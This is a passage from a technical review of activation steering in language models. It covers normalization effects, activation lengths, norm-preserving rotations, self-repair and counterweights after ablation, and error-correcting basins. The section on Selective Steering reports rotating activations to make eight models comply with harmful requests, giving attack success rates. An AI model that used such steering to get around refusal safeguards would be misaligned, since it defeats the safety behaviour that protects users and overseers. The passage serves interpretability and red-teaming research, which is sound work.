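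Luo and colleagues' result does not show what makes the steered activations harmful. Removing noise probably changes both their direction and their length, and an activation that is only too long might be much easier to repair. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports more fluent text after rescaling each steered activation to its length before steering, with the same steering applied. But its method also penalises repeated words, which would make steered text look more fluent even if length made no difference.

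## What normalization layers do to an added vector

The model's normalization layers already rescale a steered activation, so rescaling it by hand repeats that step. They also mean that the fourth premise, that later layers receive a shift proportional in size to α, cannot hold exactly. The error depends mostly on the shift's length relative to the activation's, and it can be calculated by hand.

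### The two formulas and where they apply

There are two common kinds of normalization layer. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes LayerNorm as

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of h, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The model learns the gain g and the bias b in training. RMSNorm, which Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use, leaves out the mean and the bias:

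RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = |h| / √d.

Here |h| is the length of the activation, also called its norm, and d is the number of entries.

Without gain and bias, LayerNorm turns h = (3, 1, −1, 5), which has mean 2 and variance 5, into (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). The root mean square of h is 3, so RMSNorm gives (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of entries, and doubling h would change neither of them. Adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change LayerNorm's output either, so LayerNorm removes whatever part of a steering vector is the same in every entry.

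Each layer of a transformer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, give the usual arrangement as

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h)),
next h = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′)).

There is one more normalization before the model computes the logits. A model with 32 layers therefore normalizes each token's activation 65 times.

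### What the next layer reads

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive how RMSNorm responds to a small change in its input. Applied to steering, and again ignoring the gain, their result is that adding αv changes the normalized activation by about

(√d / |h|) α v⊥,

where v⊥ is the part of v perpendicular to h. The part of v parallel to h drops out, because lengthening an activation without turning it makes no difference after rescaling. What remains is divided by |h|, so the same push has half the effect on an activation twice as long.

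Suppose we add αv to h, where h = (10, 0) is the activation and v = (0.6, 0.8) is the steering vector. When α is small, only the perpendicular component of v, 0.8, noticeably changes the normalized activation. When α is larger, the parallel component, 0.6, also matters because it changes the length that the model divides by. With α = 10, the activation becomes (16, 8), which is 27° from h. With α = −10, it becomes (4, −8), which is 63° from h in the other direction. Subtracting the vector therefore turns the activation more than twice as far as adding it, although normalization is the only nonlinear step in this example. A cosine of 0.6 between a steering vector and an activation is large, though, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

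Normalization can even reverse a vector's effect. Suppose a later layer measures the normalized activation along a unit vector w. For a small push, the measurement changes in proportion to

w·v − (w·ĥ)(v·ĥ),

where ĥ is the activation scaled to length 1. If v and w have a cosine of 0.3, adding v ought to raise the measurement. But if the activation already has a cosine of 0.7 with v and 0.6 with w, the change is proportional to 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. The push lengthens the activation, and the rescaling takes away more of w than v contributed. This can't happen when w and v are the same direction, and it requires an activation that already points strongly along both. It is a poor explanation for datasets in which a third or a half of the inputs move the wrong way.

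If a unit vector v is perpendicular to an activation of length 10, adding αv gives a vector whose cosine with v is α / √(100 + α²). After normalization, the original content is 10 / √(100 + α²) of its size without steering, so it shrinks as α increases.

| α | Length after steering | Cosine with v | Scale of original content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
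| 30 | 31.6 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 60.8 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The first 10 units of strength raise the cosine by 0.71, and the last 30 raise it by 0.04. The cosine grows nearly in proportion to strength until the added vector is about half as long as the activation. At α = 5 the cosine is 0.45, where exact proportionality would give 0.5. Jaca and colleagues also found a proportional response when they disturbed the input of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the change in its middle layers, but their disturbances were far smaller than a typical steering vector.

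Saturation explains why raising α eventually stops helping, but not why a trait fades at high strength in Bas and Novak's tests, since the cosine between the steered activation and v never falls as α rises.

Shrinking everything else probably does more harm. Suppose the context favours one word over another by 5 logits, or odds of 148 to 1, and v favours neither. Steering just before the last normalization then shrinks the gap between them. At α = 10 the gap is 3.5 logits and the odds are 34 to 1. At α = 30 the odds are about 5 to 1, and at α = 60 about 2 to 1. Words that the context had made very unlikely become likely again, and the text stops making sense. At low strengths the gap shrinks very little, because the loss grows with the square of α, from 0.5 per cent at α = 1 to 2 per cent at α = 2.

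The validity factor in *Why Steering Works* is meant to model the damage from leaving the activation manifold. With α₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = ½, it exactly equals the last column of the table, and the preference curve, kα times the factor, is proportional to the cosine column. Normalization alone produces curves of this form, so a good fit is weak evidence that distance from natural activations causes the damage. Preference falls at high strength only if p is above ½, which requires something besides a single normalization.

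### The residual stream stays enlarged

The model normalizes only the copy of the residual stream that goes into attention or the feed-forward network, so αv stays in the stream at full length. Jaca and colleagues point out that the residual connection also carries forward the parallel part that normalization removed from the layer's input.

Adding a large steering vector can reduce how much later layers change the direction of the residual stream. Normalization gives these layers inputs of a standard size, so their updates do not automatically grow with the stream. Suppose a layer writes an update of length 5, perpendicular to both the original stream and the steering vector. Without steering, this update turns a stream of length 10 by 27°. Adding a steering vector perpendicular to the stream with α = 30 increases the stream's length to 31.6, so the same update turns it by only 9°.

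The difference adds up over several layers. Ten such updates, mutually perpendicular, have a combined length of 15.8. The cosine between their sum and the final stream would be 0.85 without steering, but is 0.45 with α = 30. The steered stream's cosine with v is still 0.85 after all ten updates. The updates' combined contribution to the normalized stream is therefore about half of what it would be without steering. Real updates also change in response to steering, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

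Adding a vector parallel to the activation leaves the next layer's normalized input unchanged, but it lengthens the residual stream, so each later update changes the stream's direction less. Deleting a component's output can shorten the stream and increase the effect of the other components, which makes normalization one source of self-repair.

The norm of the residual stream also grows across layers without steering. Dang and Ngo found that in Qwen2.5 7B it rises rapidly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises sharply again near the output. A vector added early therefore makes up a shrinking share of the stream unless later layers amplify it.

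### A normalization step that blocked a trained vector

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found a case where one normalization step seems to have been the whole problem. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 28 layers, numbered from 0. They trained a separate steering vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, rather than computing it as a difference of means. Each vector started at zero, and they rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

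The unsteered model scored an average of 14.3 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks. The vector for layer 22 raised this average to 35.5 per cent, and the one for layer 25 raised it to 38.2 per cent. The vectors for layers 23 and 24 raised it to only 20.9 and 21.1 per cent.

Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the end of layer 24 and the feed-forward network of layer 25 to find out where the effect was lost. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization did about as well as the vector for layer 25, but one inserted before the normalization did not. They conclude that passing through this normalization limits what the vector can do.

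The result is stronger evidence than a failed difference-of-means vector would be, because training could search for a direction and length that worked. Which property of the normalization step was responsible is still unclear. The activations at that depth may be so long that the vector could not grow enough during training. Or the learned gain may be close to zero on the entries the vector needed, so a longer vector would hardly help. Measuring the activation lengths and the gains would distinguish these explanations.

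A vector added after the normalization, unlike one added before it, enters only the attention part of layer 25 and never becomes part of the residual stream. Its success shows that changing the attention input directly is enough, and that the vector did not have to persist.

The loss was also partial. When the model always chose its most likely next token instead of sampling, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 scored 31.4 and 33.4 per cent, compared with 24.8 without steering and 40.8 for layer 25. Llama 3.1 8B had no comparable dip at any pair of middle or late layers. This blocking may be specific to certain layers in certain models, but a researcher who tried only layer 24 would have concluded that the behaviour was hard to steer.

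### Activation lengths in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The effect of adding αv depends on |h|, so a fixed α works consistently only if activations have similar lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much the lengths vary in seven models, three quarters of the way through the layers. For four of these models, the table gives the standard deviation of length as a percentage of the mean, averaged over ten collections of text.

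| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 140.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8 | 126.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2 | 478.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7 | 99.6 | 21.1 |

At the last prompt token, activation lengths vary little in Llama and Qwen but a great deal in Gemma. Suppose the mean length is 10 and someone adds a perpendicular vector with α = 10. In Llama, activations that start one standard deviation below and above the mean length then have cosines of 0.74 and 0.68 with the added vector. In Gemma, the cosines are 0.90 and 0.55. The spread in Gemma also depends on the text, from 17 per cent for biomedical questions to 88 per cent for scientific papers, so a strength tuned on one kind of prompt may be badly wrong for another.

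The very large figures for all prompt tokens in Llama and Qwen come mostly from the first token, whose activation can have a much larger norm than the others. Adding a steering vector to that activation has little effect on the token.

Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's architecture causes the difference. Gemma 2 normalizes the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network, and also normalizes their outputs before adding them to the stream. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also reports more variable lengths in some layers of Gemma 2 2B. But it reports the same for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which normalizes only the inputs, so normalizing the outputs can't be the only cause of uneven lengths.

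One remedy is to scale the added vector by each activation's length, |h|. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds α|h|v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector v scaled to length 1, and varies α from 0 to 1. At α = 1, any activation that was perpendicular to v has a cosine of 0.71 with v after steering, whatever its length, layer or model. This scaling removes the variation due to |h|, but it does not change the saturation or the shrinking of the original content.

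### Changing direction and length separately

Ordinary addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two to find out which one matters. For each of four datasets, covering truthfulness, toxicity and two kinds of sentiment, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 256 pairs. They then compared six ways of applying these vectors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

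| Method | Keeps each activation's length | Gives every token the same cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling to the old length | Yes | No |
| Addition with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering (rotation to a set cosine) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation of every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering, then multiplying the length | No | Yes |

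Before steering anything, they checked whether the length of an activation carries information about these concepts. Linear classifiers trained on activations scaled to length 1 were within one percentage point of classifiers trained on the originals, for every model and dataset. Classifiers that received only the length scored between 45 and 58 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. This held even in Gemma, where lengths are uneven. The architecture would lead one to expect this result, since no later layer receives the length directly.

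Spherical steering turns an activation toward v without changing its length. When it and per-token addition aimed for the same cosine with v, the steered activations pointed in exactly the same direction and differed only in length. For an activation of length 10 perpendicular to v, reaching a cosine of 0.7 by addition takes α = 9.8 and makes the activation 40 per cent longer. At high cosines, the longer activations produced by addition usually gave much lower perplexity and better scores on a general knowledge test, so keeping the length fixed was not the safest choice there, even if length carries no information about the concept.

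To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the length of spherically steered activations by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia articles as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the improvement on the target behaviour in percentage points.

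| Cosine with v | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Improvement, same length | Improvement, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer cut perplexity from 151.8 to 83.5 times its normal value, and this was the best of the four lengths in all 70 comparisons. Making the activation 10 per cent shorter raised perplexity to 262.5 times normal. Even at 83.5 times its normal perplexity, though, the model is useless in practice. At cosines of 0.3 and below, where the model still works reasonably well, length made almost no difference. The target behaviour also improved less at 0.7 than at 0.3, so there was little reason to use the higher cosine.

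Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold, so a strong concept displaces other information unless the activation gets longer. The normalization formula makes this doubtful. Multiplying an activation by 1.2 leaves its normalized form unchanged, so the next layer receives the same input. The extra length can have an effect only through the residual stream, where it makes later layers' updates smaller relative to the activation. If strong steering has corrupted those updates, making them relatively smaller would reduce the damage. Shortening the updates instead of lengthening the activation should then have the same benefit, though nobody seems to have tried it.

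Other comparisons in the study suggest that length was not the main cause of damage. Plain addition and addition followed by rescaling performed almost identically. Rotating every token by the same angle also kept the length fixed, but at high strength it gave much higher perplexity than rescaled addition. Turning the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11°, raised perplexity by 22 per cent even though the length and the cosine with v stayed the same.

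The study steered at only one depth in each model and tried no multiplier above 1.2, so the best length at high strength could be even greater.

### The case for keeping the length fixed

Supporters of norm-preserving steering argue that an activation of unusual length is off-distribution and that later layers handle it badly. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering (2025) rotates activations within a plane that contains the steering direction. Dang and Ngo's Selective Steering builds on this method with a different rotation formula, and steers only the layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have opposite signs along the steering direction.

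Researchers used a rotation that keeps the activation vector's length fixed to make eight models comply with harmful requests. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a classifier judged the attack successful for 74 per cent of 104 prompts, against 13 per cent with standard Angular Steering and 39 per cent with an adaptive version. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the advantage over the standard version was only 4 points and 1 point, respectively. Perplexity stayed below the chosen limit at every angle in all eight models, and scores on five general benchmarks stayed close to normal. These results suggest that such a rotation can change refusal a great deal without badly degrading the text.

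Dang and Ngo attribute much of this to keeping the length constant, which they say Angular Steering fails to do. Their proof shows only that Angular Steering can change an activation even when the angle is set to zero, and an activation can change while its length stays the same. Suppose the part of an activation inside the plane is (3, 4) and the rest has length 12, for a total length of 13. At 0°, Angular Steering replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), and the total length is still 13. At 90°, Angular Steering produces (0, 5) and Selective Steering produces (−4, 3), and both give a total length of 13.

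Angular Steering rotates every activation to the same angle within the plane, whereas Selective Steering rotates each one by the same amount from its starting angle. To show the value of preserving length, Dang and Ngo applied both formulas to the same layers of three models. Attacks succeeded 68 to 85 per cent of the time with Selective Steering and at most 3 per cent of the time with Angular Steering. But both formulas preserve length, and Dang and Ngo used the angle that worked best for Selective Steering, which sends activations to a different place under Angular Steering.

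In all eight models, the scores for ordinary addition match those for standard Angular Steering to four decimal places, both on three harmfulness classifiers and on refusals. Two different interventions are unlikely to produce such close matches, so the comparison table probably contains no independent test of addition.

The evidence for steering only selected layers is better. When Dang and Ngo applied the same length-preserving rotation at the same angle, attacks succeeded 28 to 55 per cent of the time with every layer steered and 68 to 85 per cent with only the selected layers steered. The angle again gave an advantage to the selected layers, but this time both conditions used the same formula.

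Selective Steering thus shows that steering can work well at a fixed length, but not that fixing the length is why it works. Aparin and Gaintseva tested length directly and found that strictly preserving it does harm, though mainly at impractical steering strengths. At moderate strengths, their results show no clear advantage for either preserving or changing length. Spherical steering scored highest on the target behaviours at a cosine of 0.5, but perplexity rose to about eight times its normal level.

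## Later layers that counteract the intervention

Each layer after the steered one computes its update from an activation that contains the steering vector. If those updates offset the vector, they violate the fifth premise, that nothing downstream opposes the shift. Most evidence of such opposition comes from ablation, in which researchers delete or replace the output of one model component and see what changes. The model's output often changes less than the component's contribution would suggest, because later components partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair could also explain why steering is sometimes weak or reversed, but steering adds a signal rather than removing one, and later layers may respond differently.

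### How to measure self-repair

A component's direct effect on a token is the part of that token's logit that comes straight from the component's own output, leaving aside anything it changes in later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Researchers replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which reduces its contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later components have made up 60 per cent of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components work worse without the head.

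### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences with the correct one of two names. They found attention heads that copy that name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

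In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's top answer.

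Late feed-forward layers also responded. They normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. Together, the two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at middle layers and were roughly proportional to the loss. The relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance and almost all of the response came from reduced erasure.

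Backup and erasure can look identical in an ablation. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one always erases 70 per cent of whatever the early one adds, the total is 0.3, and ablating the early component lowers it to 0. If the later component is instead a backup that does nothing until the early one is missing and then adds 0.7, the total is 1, and the ablation lowers it to 0.7. The logit falls by 0.3 in both cases, so self-repair is 0.7 in both. But if steering doubled the early signal, the total would rise by only 0.3 with the eraser and by a full 1 with the backup, because a pure backup would not weaken steering.

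### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside these narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text, and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the components after them partly repaired the loss. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens it exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

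One source of repair is the final normalization. Consider a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else comes after it. If S is the size of the residual stream before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and deleting the head shortens the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalization alone therefore offsets 38 per cent of the loss. For one head in Pythia 160M, a small research model, each of three common ablation methods shortened the stream on more than 90 per cent of the selected tokens.

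Across many layers and models, normalization offset an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. A few extreme ratios would have dominated this average, so Rushing and Nanda counted values above 100 per cent as 100 and negative values as 0. They treat the result as a sign that normalization matters rather than as a precise measurement.

Neurons in the feed-forward layers supply more of the repair, much of it from a few neurons. In Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final layer made up for 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Many of the strongest neurons contributed by lowering the correct token's logit less after the ablation than before it, rather than by acting as backups for the head. The strongest neurons also differed between prompts. In a test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent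 of tokens.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later components, which they call counterweights, always oppose the earlier signal in proportion to its size, rather than switching on in response to an ablation. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the signal in steps. A deletion cannot test it, because it shows the response to only one change in the signal. They gave Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B pairs of statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each was true or false. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the margin.

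For each pair of statements, let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. The researchers set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. Doses below −1 push it further than the opposite statement would.

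Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and −1 on the matching false one, so m is 1. On the true statement Δ is −4, and a dose of −1 sets the neuron to −1. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −0.5 on the true statement, which partly reverses the signal, but +0.5 on the false one, which leaves half of it. Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on which statement is chosen. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found may therefore come from ablations that removed different amounts of signal on different tokens.

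To measure what a later component contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replace its activation with its value on the opposite statement, with the core there at the matching dose, and record how much of the margin disappears. This contribution, E, is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it works against it. Their law is

E = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Counterweights have a negative γ. Components with a positive γ, called relays, pass the core's signal on.

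One neuron in the last layer of Qwen has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The table compares the law with the measurements, averaged over true and false statements.

| Dose λ | E by the law | E measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified model) | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| −1 (value for the opposite statement) | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| −3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| −5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| −7 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

The neuron already lowers the margin by 2.9 in the unmodified model. As the core's signal weakens and then reverses, this reduction shrinks until the neuron instead raises the margin in favor of the original verdict. Comparing only the first and last rows would make it look as if a backup had switched on. At doses beyond −1, the response is at first larger than the linear law predicts and then levels off, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between 1 and −1.

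They tested 81 components downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, along with some parts of attention heads. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers picked components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. The pretrained versions of the four models showed the same response in the same components, so instruction training did not create it.

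The count of 68 is fairly weak evidence for a straight line, because the test checks only whether the slope is zero. Doses of ½ and −½, which the researchers left out when fitting the lines, provide a better check. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. A curve through the three points used to fit each line had about a sixth of the squared error, although allowing for curvature barely changed the slopes. The response is therefore smooth and close to proportional within the tested range, which rules out a sudden switch in most of these components.

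The model's weights partly predict the strength of the coupling. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely a core neuron's output weights align with each later component's input weights, compared with random components in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. However, alignment alone does not predict whether a component will act as a counterweight or a relay.

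The researchers also re-examined the heads Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads the intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of them were backup name movers, which had apparently opposed the main heads all along. The strongest counterweight by far was a head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict.

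This is good evidence that much of what looks like backup is reduced opposition, but it does not show that all self-repair works this way. It comes from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law would not describe a component that is inactive until an ablation activates it.

### Two estimates of the role of normalization

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they measured for the three neurons they audited, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent because the two figures are shares of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda compare the rescaling of a token's whole logit with the direct effect of the ablated head, while Ahmad and colleagues compare the rescaling of one later neuron's contribution with the total change in that contribution.

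The same small rescaling of the stream can offset a large share of a head's direct effect yet be small next to the change in a later neuron's contribution. In the earlier example, S/S′ was 1.02 and normalization repaired 38 per cent of the head's direct effect, because it acted on an existing logit of 10. Suppose a later neuron contributed −1 before the ablation and 0 afterwards. Normalization alone would have changed its contribution from −1 to −1.02, which is 2 per cent of the actual change and in the wrong direction. The contribution of the neuron in the table went from negative to positive, which rescaling alone can never cause.

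The interventions also differ. Deleting an important component usually shortens the residual stream, but setting a neuron to the value it takes on the opposite statement does not necessarily do so. The 4.5 per cent comes from Qwen at a dose of −7 on true statements, where the stream was about 12 per cent longer than normal. The extra length shrank the neuron's contribution of −2.86 by about 0.3, but the measured change was 6.9. Ahmad and colleagues note that their audit does not apply to deletions.

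### From ablation to steering

We can only infer what these results imply for steering, because steering adds a vector and leaves every component in place. In the simplest case, later layers oppose the added signal in strict proportion to its size. Suppose each unit of steering strength directly adds 1 to the logit difference and counterweights subtract 0.7. The net effect is 0.3 per unit, and doubling α still doubles it. The first-order prediction already includes this opposition, because J(h) covers all the later layers. Proportional counterweights therefore make a vector weaker than its direct effect suggests, but not less predictable. The user can raise α to compensate, but this increases the activation's norm and makes it less natural.

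To reverse the effect of steering, later layers would have to remove more than the vector adds. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation of only 70 per cent, and in their experiments the average response to ablating an attention layer was smaller than the loss at every layer past 13. Reversal is more plausible on the tokens where Rushing and Nanda saw repair exceed the loss. If later layers respond proportionally to additions as well as removals, adding more of the head's output on those tokens would lower the correct token's logit, making the input anti-steerable. But part of the excess repair may come from normalization, which works differently when a vector is added. None of these studies shows that excess repair is common enough to explain why a third of inputs move the wrong way.

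The dose law also has not been tested at some of the doses that a steering vector produces. Ahmad and colleagues group fixed-strength steering with ablations that give a component the same value on every prompt, but adding a vector preserves the differences between prompts. If steering subtracts 4 from the neuron whose activation is 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, the activations become −1 and −5, which are doses of −1 and +3. Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above 1, so it is unknown how counterweights respond on inputs that, like the false statement, already lean towards the steering target.

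Steering could in principle take effect suddenly if the compensation by later layers saturates. Suppose these layers cancel 90% of the intervention until α reaches 4, after which the amount they cancel stays at 3.6. The net effect is 0.4 at α = 4 but 2.4 at α = 6. To someone raising α gradually, the vector would seem useless and then abruptly start working, much as if the activation had crossed the boundary of a stable region.

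The verdict margins in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments show no such jump. The table shows how much the margin on true statements falls with each equal step in dose.

| Step in dose | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| −1 to −3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| −3 to −5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| −5 to −7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Only Llama's steps grow, and only slightly. Ahmad and colleagues regard the shrinking steps in Gemma and Qwen as a sign of growing compensation, but their law doesn't predict shrinking steps. Proportional compensation would leave the steps equal, and saturating compensation would enlarge them. The longer residual stream explains some of the shrinkage. Undoing the rescaling raises Qwen's last step from 2.2 to about 2.9, but that is still far below the first step, so something else must also limit the effect of strong doses. Perhaps the core's own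 influence levels off.

Normalization should also affect steering differently from the deletion of a head. A large steering vector usually lengthens the residual stream, so S/S′ falls below 1 and the existing logits shrink. For example, adding a vector of length 5 to a perpendicular stream of length 10 just before the final normalization makes S/S′ about 0.89. If the vector's direct effect on the logit difference is 2 and the target answer was behind by 4, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a total change of 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. If the target was already ahead by 4, the change is −0.4 + 1.8 = 1.4. Normalization would therefore slightly help a vector overturn the model's original answer, whereas it offsets the deletion of a helpful head.

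### Compensation measured under steering

To measure how attention heads respond to an added signal, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium counteracted the addition by reducing its direct effect in proportion to the amount added, which was one, three or five times the original output. Other heads strengthened their output instead, and the experiment did not measure the effect on the final logits.

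In an experiment closer to ordinary steering, Ahmad and colleagues trained a vector to reverse the true-or-false verdict and added it to the output of every attention and feed-forward layer at the last token. In each model, between 3 and 10 interpretable components that had opposed the correct verdict or had no effect on it now supported it, against the direction of steering. Many of these components had also responded to the change of dose. The steering still reversed the verdicts on both true and false statements in Qwen, but only on false statements in Llama and Gemma, and on neither in Mistral.

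The counterweights do not clearly explain the failure in Mistral, because one neuron compensated strongly even where steering had a large effect. On true statements, the neuron's contribution rose from −1.9 to +1.0, and the margin fell only from 4.6 to 4.2. On false statements, its contribution rose from −2.1 to +1.2, but the margin fell from 7.0 to 0.65. The experiment used only one steering strength, so it cannot show whether the neuron's response was proportional. The vector was also added at every layer, so part of the change may come from vectors added just before the neuron, and not from a response to the earlier push.

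Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe a less gradual way that later layers can oppose an intervention. They rotated activations through a full circle at constant length, passed them through several layers, and checked where the layers drew neighbouring points together or pushed them apart. Natural activations lay in separate regions, called basins, within which the layers kept neighbouring points close. Two natural activations were usually separated by a barrier, where a small rotation changed the output a lot. Artificial activations with the same mean and spread as the natural ones tended to share one basin.

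Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. At first, many of these shrank in norm from one layer to the next, whereas natural activations grow. After more layers, they grew at nearly the natural rate. The researchers infer that later layers move unnatural activations back towards natural regions, and that steering succeeds when it pushes an activation into a different basin. The evidence that activations return to these regions is indirect, because an activation could grow at a natural rate without being near any natural activation.

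A counterweight cancels the same share of every push, whereas a basin, like a stable region, mainly resists pushes that do not cross its edge. With a basin, a fixed α would therefore work on inputs near the edge and do nothing on the rest. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found neighbouring basins for refusal and compliance along the refusal direction. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength needed to move each activation into the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19 per cent fewer tokens in other languages and 4 per cent more in Chinese. The gain supports adapting the strength to the input, though it would also appear if inputs needed different amounts of steering for reasons unrelated to basins.

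Several other papers appeal to compensation by later layers without isolating it from other explanations. *MoRFI* (2026) steered fine-tuned models to recover lost knowledge, and in Llama 3.1 8B the best strengths moved activations 1.9 to 3.9 times as far as fine-tuning had. The overshoot did no apparent harm. The paper calls this consistent with self-repair but leaves measuring it to future work. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several layers to keep later layers from pulling the activation back. Better steering with this method would not by itself show compensation, because adding vectors at more layers also makes the total push larger. Ahmad and colleagues cite *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) as showing that layers reduce the effect of the layer just before them.

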